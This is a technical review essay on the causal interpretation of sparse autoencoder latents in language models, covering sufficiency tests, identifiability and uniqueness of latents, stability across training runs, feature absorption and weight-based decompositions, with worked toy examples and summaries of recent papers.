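VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to 12,135 people in a US health survey. An earlier analysis of the same survey had found that people in the top third for life satisfaction had 0.74 times the bottom third's risk of dying. Individually, four of the five items had risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a ratio of 0.98, practically no association. The test statistic was 57.25. Under the structural reading, it should average 4 and be this large in about one in 90 billion samples.

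This version of the test uses estimated loadings, so it assumes that the noise in different items is independent. A second version needs no loadings but requires at least three groups. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt formed four groups by combining survival with earlier exercise habits, and obtained a test statistic of 141.73. It would average 8 if the structural reading were correct.

So no single latent behind the five answers accounts for their relationship with mortality. The rejection doesn't establish what does, which could be the items themselves or several latents. Passing the test wouldn't have proved the structural reading either. The example with four causes passes even if the factor has no effect, because 2.25 divided by a loading of 1 is the same for every variable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt suggest repeating the test with many outcomes and treatments, and looking at items one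 at a time until that evidence is available.

Experimenters face a similar problem when the outcome is a latent factor η, because a treatment might change the answers without changing η. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) rules this out by assuming that the treatment doesn't affect the errors in measuring η.

The test extends to several factors, but it constrains the data only if there are more items than factors. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has entries, so some combination of latents could account for almost any difference between groups, and the test would have almost no power.

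### From questionnaire items to activations

The SAE equation resembles a factor model, with the entries of the activation as the items, the coefficients fᵢ as the factors, and the SAE error term as the noise. Extending the critique from questionnaires to networks is an argument by analogy, so it matters where the analogy holds.

The output is F(H), a function of the whole of H, so the prompt can affect it only through H, and no hidden variable can confound H with the output. The questionnaire is different because its five answers don't determine whether someone dies. The argument requires H to include everything that the layer passes on, but researchers train some SAEs on the output of one component within a layer, and other information bypasses that component.

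Confounding returns when we consider only part of H. Split H into one latent's score and the remainder. A request for help with a poison might raise a latent for harmfulness and also change how the activations encode chemistry, urgency and the form of a question. Across prompts, the remainder varies with the score and separately affects the output, so it is a confounder. The earlier-layer concept that Joshi and colleagues warned about confounds the score in this way, because it can affect the output only through H. Unlike smoking in the transplant example, the remainder is recorded. But adjusting for it is difficult because of the positivity problem, since two prompts almost never have the same remainder and different scores.

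Factor models and SAEs differ in the direction of causation. In a factor model, η produces the answers, whereas an SAE computes its latents from H, which the network's later layers take as their input. Deleting the SAE therefore doesn't change the model's outputs. This makes the structural claim, read literally, false for every SAE latent. We don't need a test to reject it, and a statement like "this latent causes refusals" can be true only in a weaker sense.

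### Latents as a sufficient summary

One such meaning is that the output depends on H only through the latents. Write f(H) for all the latents at all positions. They are a sufficient summary of H if some function G satisfies

$$F(H) = G(f(H))$$

Any two values of H with the same latents must give the same output. This corresponds to VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's condition that Z be independent of the items given η. H determines the output, so the output can be independent of H given the latents only if the latents also determine it.

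The idea has a precedent in work on causal variables that summarize many smaller ones. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) puts two detailed states of a system in the same causal class if setting either one has the same effects. For instance, the exact firing times of many neurons are a detailed state, and the presence of a 30 Hz rhythm is a summary. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) divides what an image reveals about a behavior into a visual cause and a "spurious correlate", which helps to predict the behavior but has no effect on it. An SAE latent could likewise be a cause of a model's behavior or only a spurious correlate of it.

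To test whether the latents are sufficient, we vary the activations H while holding the latents fixed. For example, if the latents are the scores along v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v₂ = (0, 0, 1), the activation (2, 1, 3) has latents 2 and 3. Adding (0.8, −0.6, 0) changes the activation to (2.8, 0.4, 3) but leaves both latents unchanged. If the output is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃, it stays at 13, as sufficiency requires. If the output is x₁ + x₃, it rises from 5 to 5.8, so these latents are not a sufficient summary.

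With a real SAE, many changes to the activations could produce this kind of failure. A common type of SAE computes each latent as max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), where wᵢ is a vector of weights and cᵢ is a constant. A small change to x doesn't change any latent if the change is perpendicular to the wᵢ of every active latent. If x has 512 entries and 50 latents are active, at least 462 independent directions meet this condition.

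If the latents are sufficient, the gradient of F with respect to the activation must be a weighted sum of the vectors wᵢ of the active latents. A researcher with access to the network can therefore check all small changes at once with one backward pass. In the toy case, the gradient (3, 4, 1) passes because it equals 5v₁ + v₂. The gradient (1, 0, 1) fails because it leaves (0.64, −0.48, 0) unexplained, and that part produces the rise of 0.8. For larger changes, the researcher can swap SAE error terms between prompts, recompute the latents to confirm that they haven't changed, and compare the outputs.

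Exact sufficiency will almost always fail because the SAE error term usually has some effect, so it is more useful to measure how much the output still varies when the latents are fixed. Sufficiency alone is also too weak a test, because H itself and the output both satisfy it trivially. For example, a "latent" defined as the log-probability of refusing would pass the test for refusals but explain nothing. Sufficiency becomes informative when a few latents summarize H for many different outputs. Even then, it is a property of the whole set, so a claim about one latent still requires evidence about that latent.

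### Why random prompts do not randomize latents

Drawing prompts at random can't replace editing activations, even though randomization normally removes confounding. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) explains why, using experiments in which people read texts. It calls a property of a text a latent treatment if an experimenter can change it only by changing the text.

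Their example concerns whether negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout. Some advertisements also focus on policy, which the researcher does not record.

| | Not about policy | About policy |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout after a non-negative ad | 40% | 50% |
| Turnout after a negative ad | 35% | 39% |
| Non-negative ads, as a share of all ads | 20% | 40% |
| Negative ads, as a share of all ads | 30% | 10% |

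Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points in one column and by 11 in the other. Each column contains half of the advertisements, so negativity lowers turnout by 8 points on average. If the researcher assigns advertisements to voters at random and compares the averages, turnout is 36% after negative advertisements and 46.7% after the others, a difference of 10.7 points. Random assignment makes the two groups of voters comparable, but the negative advertisements are still less often about policy.

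The simple comparison is correct if the unrecorded properties are independent of the treatment or don't affect the average response. These are the usual conditions for ruling out omitted-variable bias in observational research. They can't hold for every property one might define. For example, a copy of the treatment label that is wrong for 20% of texts correlates with the treatment and appears to affect the outcome. So the researcher has to commit to some set of properties that accounts for people's responses.

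The same reasoning applies to prompts and latents. A set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones may also differ in topic, length and tone, and drawing at random from each set preserves those differences. Political scientists often run the same risk. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments and found that in 66%, another property of the text could change along with the treatment, and that 97% used only one text per condition. They recommend using many texts per condition so that researchers can measure other properties and adjust for them. Every confounder of this kind is in the text, which is an advantage over most observational research. *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) extends this adjustment by using a generative model's internal representation to account for the rest of the text.

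An averaged form of sufficiency is enough for such experiments. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) allows the same reader to respond differently to two documents with the same latent properties, as long as the average responses are equal. This assumes that whatever else in the text affects the response is orthogonal to the measured properties. For a network, the analogous condition would let the rest of H affect the output if it doesn't vary systematically with the latents. That could justify a claim about the average over prompts but not about a single prompt.

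Discovering the latents from the data adds another risk. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022), the published version of that paper, warns that a researcher who estimates the latent representation and its effects from the same data may overfit or create a new identification problem. It recommends splitting the sample, which is just as easy to do with prompts.

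### Features of the activations and features of the model

Latents can be a sufficient summary and still misdescribe how the network works. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, distinguish features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of the recorded activations, from features of the model, which are the quantities its computations use. They argue that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation, as a standard SAE does, is likely to yield features of the activations.

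In one of its examples, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and the later layers use color and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will assign one to each kind of object, because then each object activates one latent instead of two. These latents pass the sufficiency test, since they determine both color and shape, but the later layers don't use "red square" as a unit.

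The Apollo researchers added in the comments that SAEs don't always combine features in this way. If every pairing of three colors and three shapes were present at once, a dictionary with a latent for each pairing would need nine active latents, while one with separate latents for colors and shapes would need six. Which dictionary is sparser therefore depends on which features occur together in the data, and the later layers may use either description.

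Another example in the post is a layer that computes x². A small version has three units with activations max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2). The next layer adds these with weights 1, 2 and 2. The table also shows a score along the direction (2, −1, 0), which is not rescaled to length one.

| x | Activation | Score along (2, −1, 0) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 |
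| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 4 | 9 |

The score predicts the output perfectly on these inputs. But adding (2, −1, 0) to the activation changes the output by 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, so steering along this direction has no effect. The direction is a by-product of using several units to compute one number. The gradient of the output, which is (1, 2, 2) everywhere, gives the direction that does matter. One commenter made this point about the post's version of the example.

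Other commenters replied that researchers can already catch such mistakes by steering or ablating a feature. That works for x² but less well for the colored shapes, because removing "red square" removes both red and square, which does change the output. The Apollo researchers accepted that interventions give some evidence about whether a feature is causal, but asked how anyone would distinguish a feature of the model from a direction that is merely close to one.

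Another objection was that a decomposition into human concepts is useful even if the model divides things up differently. The reply was that individual neurons also describe the activations completely, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to find the model's features from its later computations. The objection seems right when the goal is to monitor whether a concept is present, because a "red square" latent detects red squares however the later layers work. But how the model divides things up matters for predicting the effect of an edit.

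The Apollo researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why they put "may" in the title. Constructed examples show that the problem can arise, but not how common it is in trained models. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured a related failure in a toy setting with known features. Bal counted a feature as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, and then ablated and steered the matching latents. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the recovered features were causally inert, and in a degraded one up to 77% were, because the latent never became active when the feature was present, even though the SAE had found the right direction.

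### Decomposing the weights instead

The Apollo post suggested decomposing a network's weights, since they contain all of its computations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece multiplies u_c by the activation's dot product with v_c and adds the result to the matrix's output. These pieces sum to the weights the network uses, whereas researchers compute an SAE latent separately from the network's own computation.

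A second network estimates each piece's importance at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is partly or fully removed. Removing all of them at once would be too weak a test, because two pieces with opposite effects can cancel. It would also allow a useless decomposition with a separate piece for every training text, each reproducing the right output for that text alone.

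Much like the sufficiency test, this method holds fixed what supposedly matters and varies everything else to see whether the output changes, but it does so with weights instead of activations. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, with an average of 205 at each token position. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with nonzero importance, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

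Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal did the most damage. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so removing some of these sets changes the output drastically. They want more robustness than this but don't think it should be complete, because a search can exploit faint noise in combinations that nobody would try in practice. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

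A weight matrix also has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't show which pieces the model uses on real text, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Their method ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. They applied it to single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

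For one matrix in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, Cao and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the one text in five that did not belong with a given piece. It succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces. With pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it succeeded 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. That score measures whether the texts that activate a piece resemble one another, not what the piece does to the output. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces are easier to interpret in larger models, but they no longer train for the ability to ignore the rest of the matrix.

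## When the latents themselves are unique

Activations, like weight matrices, have many possible decompositions. Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations about equally well using different directions, so whether a claim such as "latent 512 causes refusals" is true depends on which SAE the researcher trained.

Two SAEs can differ harmlessly by listing the same directions in a different order or scaling their latents differently, because we can still translate every claim about one SAE into a claim about the other. Latents are unique up to reordering and rescaling if decompositions that meet the stated requirements can differ only in these two ways. Each latent in one decomposition is then a constant multiple of its counterpart in any other.

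### A rotation that fits equally well

Suppose an activation has two entries, z₁ and z₂, which vary across prompts as independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and we can recover every activation exactly from them. Both descriptions fit perfectly, and recording more prompts will never favor one over the other.

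Let the output be F = 3z₁. In the original description, the first latent has an effect of 3 and the second has none. But F also equals 2.12u₁ − 2.12u₂, so in the rotated description both latents affect the output, equally and in opposite directions. A researcher who edits the network will confirm whichever description she started with, because each description correctly predicts the effects of its own edits. Even with access to the network, she can measure only what an edit does and can't determine which edit counts as changing "the latent".

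A causal claim about a specific edit doesn't require the latents to be unique. For example, whether adding 2 × v at layer 12 makes refusals more common doesn't depend on what other directions would do. A researcher needs uniqueness to claim that the model has a latent for harmfulness and that this latent, rather than a mixture of it with others, causes refusals. Steering vectors and circuits raise the same difficulty, since different ones can produce the same behavior.

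### Independent factors

Now let z₁ and z₂ be independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1. The same rotation gives:

| z₁ | z₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The rotated factors are uncorrelated but no longer independent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't. A researcher who requires independent factors can therefore reject the rotation.

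Linear independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the activation is a linear mixture of independent factors and searches for the linear transformation that separates them. The factors are unique up to reordering and rescaling, including changes of sign, if at most one of them is Gaussian and no factor's direction is a linear combination of the others' directions.

Both assumptions are a problem for SAEs. A dictionary with more directions than the activation has entries must contain directions that are combinations of others. The concepts in a text are also rarely independent. For example, a text that mentions Paris is more likely to mention France. Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, relax the independence assumption. In their model, latents can depend on latents at earlier tokens and on one another at the same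 token, and only the remaining noise has to be independent and non-Gaussian. To recover individual latents, they also assume that any latent that affects others at the same token affects at least one that no other latent affects. They report that the relationships they found in real activations roughly fit their assumptions, but this is weak support because their training procedure favors sparse relationships. Their method still allows no more latents than the activation has entries.

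If the factors can combine nonlinearly, even independence doesn't make them unique. For example, if two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a standard Gaussian by treating it as a percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. This turns the values (0.84, 0.50) into (0.76, 0.24). The new factors are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones, and a flexible nonlinear model can generate the same activations from either pair. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) starts from an impossibility result of this kind that Hyvärinen and Pajunen published in 1999. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) explains a later proof by Locatello and colleagues that infinitely many models with different,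 entangled factors fit any given dataset. Ruling out the alternatives requires an assumption about how the factors combine, or some further information.

### Sparse dictionaries

SAEs assume that directions combine linearly, and they use sparsity in place of independence. Whether this makes the latents unique depends partly on how much the directions overlap. A dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (7, 7) is then 7 times the first direction plus 7 times the second, and also 5 times the third plus 5 times the fourth. Both decompositions use two active latents. Ablating one latent removes (7, 0) or (0, 7) in the first decomposition and (4, 3) or (3, 4) in the second.

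The *coherence* μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of its directions, which is 0.96 here. If every activation uses at most k latents, two codes for the same activation differ in at most 2k places, so the code is unique if no 2k directions can cancel out. A standard result guarantees this when

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

For the four directions above, the guarantee covers only one active latent. It is also too weak for many real SAEs. Among K directions in N dimensions, some pair must have a cosine similarity of at least √((K − N)/(N(K − 1))). With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, that minimum is 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents, even for the best possible dictionary. SAEs of this size often use 40 or more.

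Codes may still be unique, because the guarantee is stricter than it needs to be. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions almost never cancel exactly. But since an SAE also leaves an error term, directions that nearly cancel can cause trouble too. The *restricted isometry property* rules this out by requiring that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

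for every sufficiently sparse code z, where D is the matrix of directions and δ is well below 1. In other words, a rebuilt activation has to be about as long as its code.

For the dictionary itself to be unique, the latents must also occur in enough different combinations. If two latents always fire together in the same proportion, a single direction can replace both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a strong form of uniqueness in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary that satisfies the lower half of the isometry condition, and that every combination of K latents occurs with enough variation in strength. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind has the same size and sparsity, and any smaller one must use at least twice as many latents for some activations.

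Peng and colleagues give an intuition for this. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, she would have to combine that word with one for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better. The argument fails if trees never appear without sidewalks. Text probably doesn't contain every combination of concepts, and some combinations are impossible, such as a lion that isn't an animal. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the premise that activations have this structure.

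### Building an SAE with a uniqueness guarantee

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes a condition that is easier to check. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This condition only establishes repeatability, since two runs could agree on the same wrong answer. But if two runs disagree, at most one of them can have found the model's true features, assuming there are any.

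They first proved that a stable dictionary isn't enough. Their proof uses directions like the four above, where two encoders with the same dictionary produce different codes without any loss of accuracy. They then proved that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small for almost all activations.
- The isometry condition holds for the latents active on any two prompts taken together. It need not hold for combinations that never occur.
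- The sets of active latents vary enough. For example, no two latents always fire together.
- For each set of active latents, their strengths vary freely over some region.

With everything else fixed, the remaining differences between runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues first stated a weaker version of the last condition. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they found that the strengths must also vary among prompts that share a set of active latents in the other SAE, and they corrected the theorem.

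They tested three changes to a TopK SAE, a common type that keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The first allows negative coefficients, because ordinary SAEs often use two opposite directions for one concept, which pushes the coherence close to 1. The second adds a penalty for violating the isometry condition. The third replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. They trained every version several times on synthetic data made from a known dictionary of random directions, and on layer-12 activations from Pythia-160M. Overlap between two runs is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either, after matching the dictionaries.

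| SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| + negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| + isometry penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| + five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The full version is almost perfectly repeatable on synthetic data. On Pythia, it reconstructs activations best but has the lowest overlap of the four. It still improves on TopK in the distance between two runs' codes, which is 0.30 compared with 0.49 for TopK.

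The Pythia results don't contradict the theorem, because the trained SAEs don't meet its conditions. The activations have length one, so a squared error of 0.15 is not small. For the combinations of latents most likely to interfere, the squared length of the rebuilt vector typically differs from that of the code by about 43% in the TopK SAE and 34% with the penalty. Nelson and colleagues mainly blame the optimization for the remaining instability, and add that the SAEs may be too small. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations don't come from a sparse dictionary in the way the synthetic data do.

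### Do different training runs find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order, and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on the smaller model from the first comparison, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

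Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. Yet its partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. A convincing description is therefore no evidence that the same latent would appear in another SAE.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in three quarters of the runs. This is much higher than 42%, but they compared only directions and used a smaller dictionary on a different model. Masking unstable latents did less damage to the model's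 predictions than masking a quarter as many stable ones.

The instability may come from too little data, which more training could fix. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents have stabilized. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so more data doesn't solve the whole problem.

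Paulo and Belrose offer another explanation for their results, which is that training gets stuck at different solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues also found evidence that the data don't fully determine the latents. Although the unstable latents differed between runs, together they covered nearly the same subspace of activations. To see how this could happen, they made synthetic data from 80 ordinary directions and 20 directions that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary directions almost every time, but a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. As with the two Gaussian factors, the data determined the plane but not the directions within it. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. Where it does, a researcher could still ablate the whole subspace and make a causal claim about it, since different runs recover nearly the same subspace.

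Stability also depends on the type of SAE, and SAEs that penalize the total size of the coefficients were far more stable in both studies. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, about 80% of these SAEs' latents were stable, but at a similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. The penalty may help by breaking ties. Of the two codes for (7, 7), the one with total size 10 has a lower penalty than the one with 14, while TopK with k = 2 doesn't distinguish between them. Breaking ties this way makes the answer repeatable, but the rule is part of the SAE's training objective and doesn't come from the network.

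SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights served as a control. Few of their latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds along with reconstruction error.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this choice by "stitching", or inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction.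 In GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE (43%) fell below this threshold when compared with an SAE of 768 latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

A dictionary twice as large can be expected to contain new entries, and the old entries could still be correct. In their other, more troubling experiment, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a large SAE from only 2,304 others, with about four active at a time. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words that start with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what the large SAE found. And even if one direction is roughly a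 sum of others, the model may not compute it by adding them.

Peng and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They proved that if activations come from a sparse dictionary and researchers choose the sparsity well, larger SAEs should recover more of the dictionary's latents, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents at size 4,096 had a match in all five of the larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance.

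These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Common latents tend to reappear, while rare ones often don't. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones. It is unclear whether the 70% figure would hold for the layer activations of a language model that generates text. Persistence is also a weaker property than uniqueness, and a researcher who has trained only one SAE would have to train more to find out which of its latents persist.

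### Absorption and hedging

Even a latent that reappears in every run can be a distorted version of a concept. Suppose a model has one direction, v, for words that start with L, and a perpendicular direction, w, for lions. The activation for "lion" is v + w. A dictionary with separate latents for v and w needs both to reconstruct this activation, but a dictionary with a latent along v + w needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favors a "lion" latent that includes the first-letter direction, and the "starts with L" latent does not activate on that word. Researchers call this *feature absorption*, and Paulo and Belrose describe the same example.

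Absorption can mislead researchers studying causes. Ablating the "starts with L" latent on a prompt about lions has no effect, even if the model uses the first letter there, because the latent is already zero. The underlying problem is that "lion" never occurs without its first letter. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that broad latents lost to narrower ones return in larger SAEs trained with a suitable sparsity. In their tests on word prefixes, places and species, recovery was best at the two largest sizes, and some broad latents disappeared and came back.

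*Feature hedging*, by contrast, occurs when a dictionary has too few latents for correlated concepts. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and their strengths have variances of 2.5 and 1.8, but the dictionary has room for only one direction. If the strengths are uncorrelated, the direction that minimizes the squared error is (1, 0), the direction of the higher-variance concept. If their covariance is 1.2, it is (0.8, 0.6). Steering along that latent changes both concepts, so the researcher may credit one of them with an effect that belongs to the other. A larger dictionary has room for both directions, but it also has room for more latents like "lion" that absorb others.

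### Information that can single out the latents

Recorded activations alone do not resolve these ambiguities, but a researcher can collect other information, such as pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which are trained to find latents in which the differences between paired activations are sparse.

This works even for the two Gaussian factors. If two texts differ by 1 in z₁ and not at all in z₂, the difference is (1, 0) in the original latents and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated ones, so the original description is sparser. The method relies on pairs that change the concepts in enough different combinations. If every pair that changes the sentiment also changes the topic by the same amount, the differences are (1, 1) in the original latents and (1.41, 0) in the rotated ones. The wrong description is then the sparser one,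 and the error can't be detected from the pairs alone.

*Causal representation learning* generalizes this idea. It aims to recover hidden causal variables, and often the relationships between them, from data collected under different conditions. In an example from Lachapelle and colleagues, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball, and the hidden variables are their positions. If a recorded action moves only the robot, a model with separate positions needs fewer causal links than one that mixes them together. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that choosing the model with the fewest links can separate the variables, even if nobody knows which variables an intervention affects. If the links aren't sparse in the right pattern, some variables stay mixed, and the theory predicts which ones.

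The uniqueness results assume that we could compute the hidden variables exactly from noiseless observations, that there are no more variables than observed dimensions, and that variables don't affect one another at the same moment. The interventions must also have sufficiently varied effects. A language model can easily violate these assumptions, for instance if its latent for French text influences its latent for France at the same token. The experiments supporting these results all use synthetic data.

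"Intervention" has a different meaning here. In Lachapelle and colleagues' theory, an intervention changes a hidden variable before the observations arise, which for a language model would mean changing the text. Editing an activation can't substitute for this, because the researcher would first have to know which direction corresponds to the latent.

Changes in the model's behavior can also help make the latents unique. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues imagine a model that reads short biographies and says whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It says yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. Goyal and colleagues divide the model's outputs into classes and assume that each concept is the only one that has to change to move some input from one class to another. For example, only gender separates the accountants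 who get a yes from those who get a no. They also assume that the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts. Under these assumptions, the concepts are unique up to reordering and rescaling.

To test this, they used real biographies with simulated behavior. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 0.86 on a measure of how well each latent isolates one concept. The best SAE scored 0.76, even when they used the true concepts to choose its latents. But they designed the simulated behavior to satisfy their assumption, and their method, unlike the SAEs, was trained on the behavior classes. They also applied the method to refusals and interpreted the two latents it found as harmfulness and topic. They couldn't verify the assumption there, and it would fail if, for example, the model moved between classes only when both concepts changed.

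The network's design provides a further constraint. Parts of each layer apply a simple function to one number, or neuron, at a time. For example, the function max(0, x) turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees as before, apply the function and rotate back, we get (0, 0) instead. So a network with rotated neurons would compute something different. Paulo and Belrose point out that reordering neurons makes no difference, and neither does scaling one up before this function and back down afterwards. The neurons therefore have the kind of uniqueness that SAE latents lack, and we can find them without training anything.

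A unique neuron can still be hard to interpret. Leask and colleagues recount that researchers first hoped individual neurons would be the units of explanation, but turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

The argument from the network's design covers only places where such a function acts on each number separately. It largely does not apply to the activations that pass between layers, because we can rotate them and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Even where each neuron is unique, a concept may be spread over several of them. In the layer that computes x² with three units, for example, the next layer uses a weighted sum of all three.

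### Unique latents without effects

A latent can be unique and still have no effect on the model's output. ICA can recover the two coin flips from the activations, up to order and scale. If the output is F = 3z₁, then z₂ has no effect on it, even though z₂ is as unique as z₁. The latents are unique because of how the activations vary, but their effects depend on what the later layers do with them.

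Menon and colleagues found latents like this in small models they trained on artificial languages. One language consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments, so the model has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. One SAE latent fired when exactly one expression was missing and never otherwise. Menon and colleagues fixed this latent at zero, at its largest observed value or at the negative of that value while the model completed unfinished sequences. In the examples they report, the sequences needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the model supplied the right number under every setting. Changing a latent that fired only on adjectives likewise had essentially no visible effect on another model's sentences. The first model must have kept count somehow, perhaps in other latents, but it did not depend on the latent that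 fired when one expression was missing.

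## Why decoding a concept does not give the effect of changing it

A probe could have used Menon and colleagues' latent to detect when one expression was missing, even though changing the latent did not affect what the model wrote. Researchers who trained probes on language models found this problem years before SAEs became popular. Their experiments showed that a probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior, since it may have learned the task itself or may detect information that the model never uses.

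### What a probe's accuracy measures

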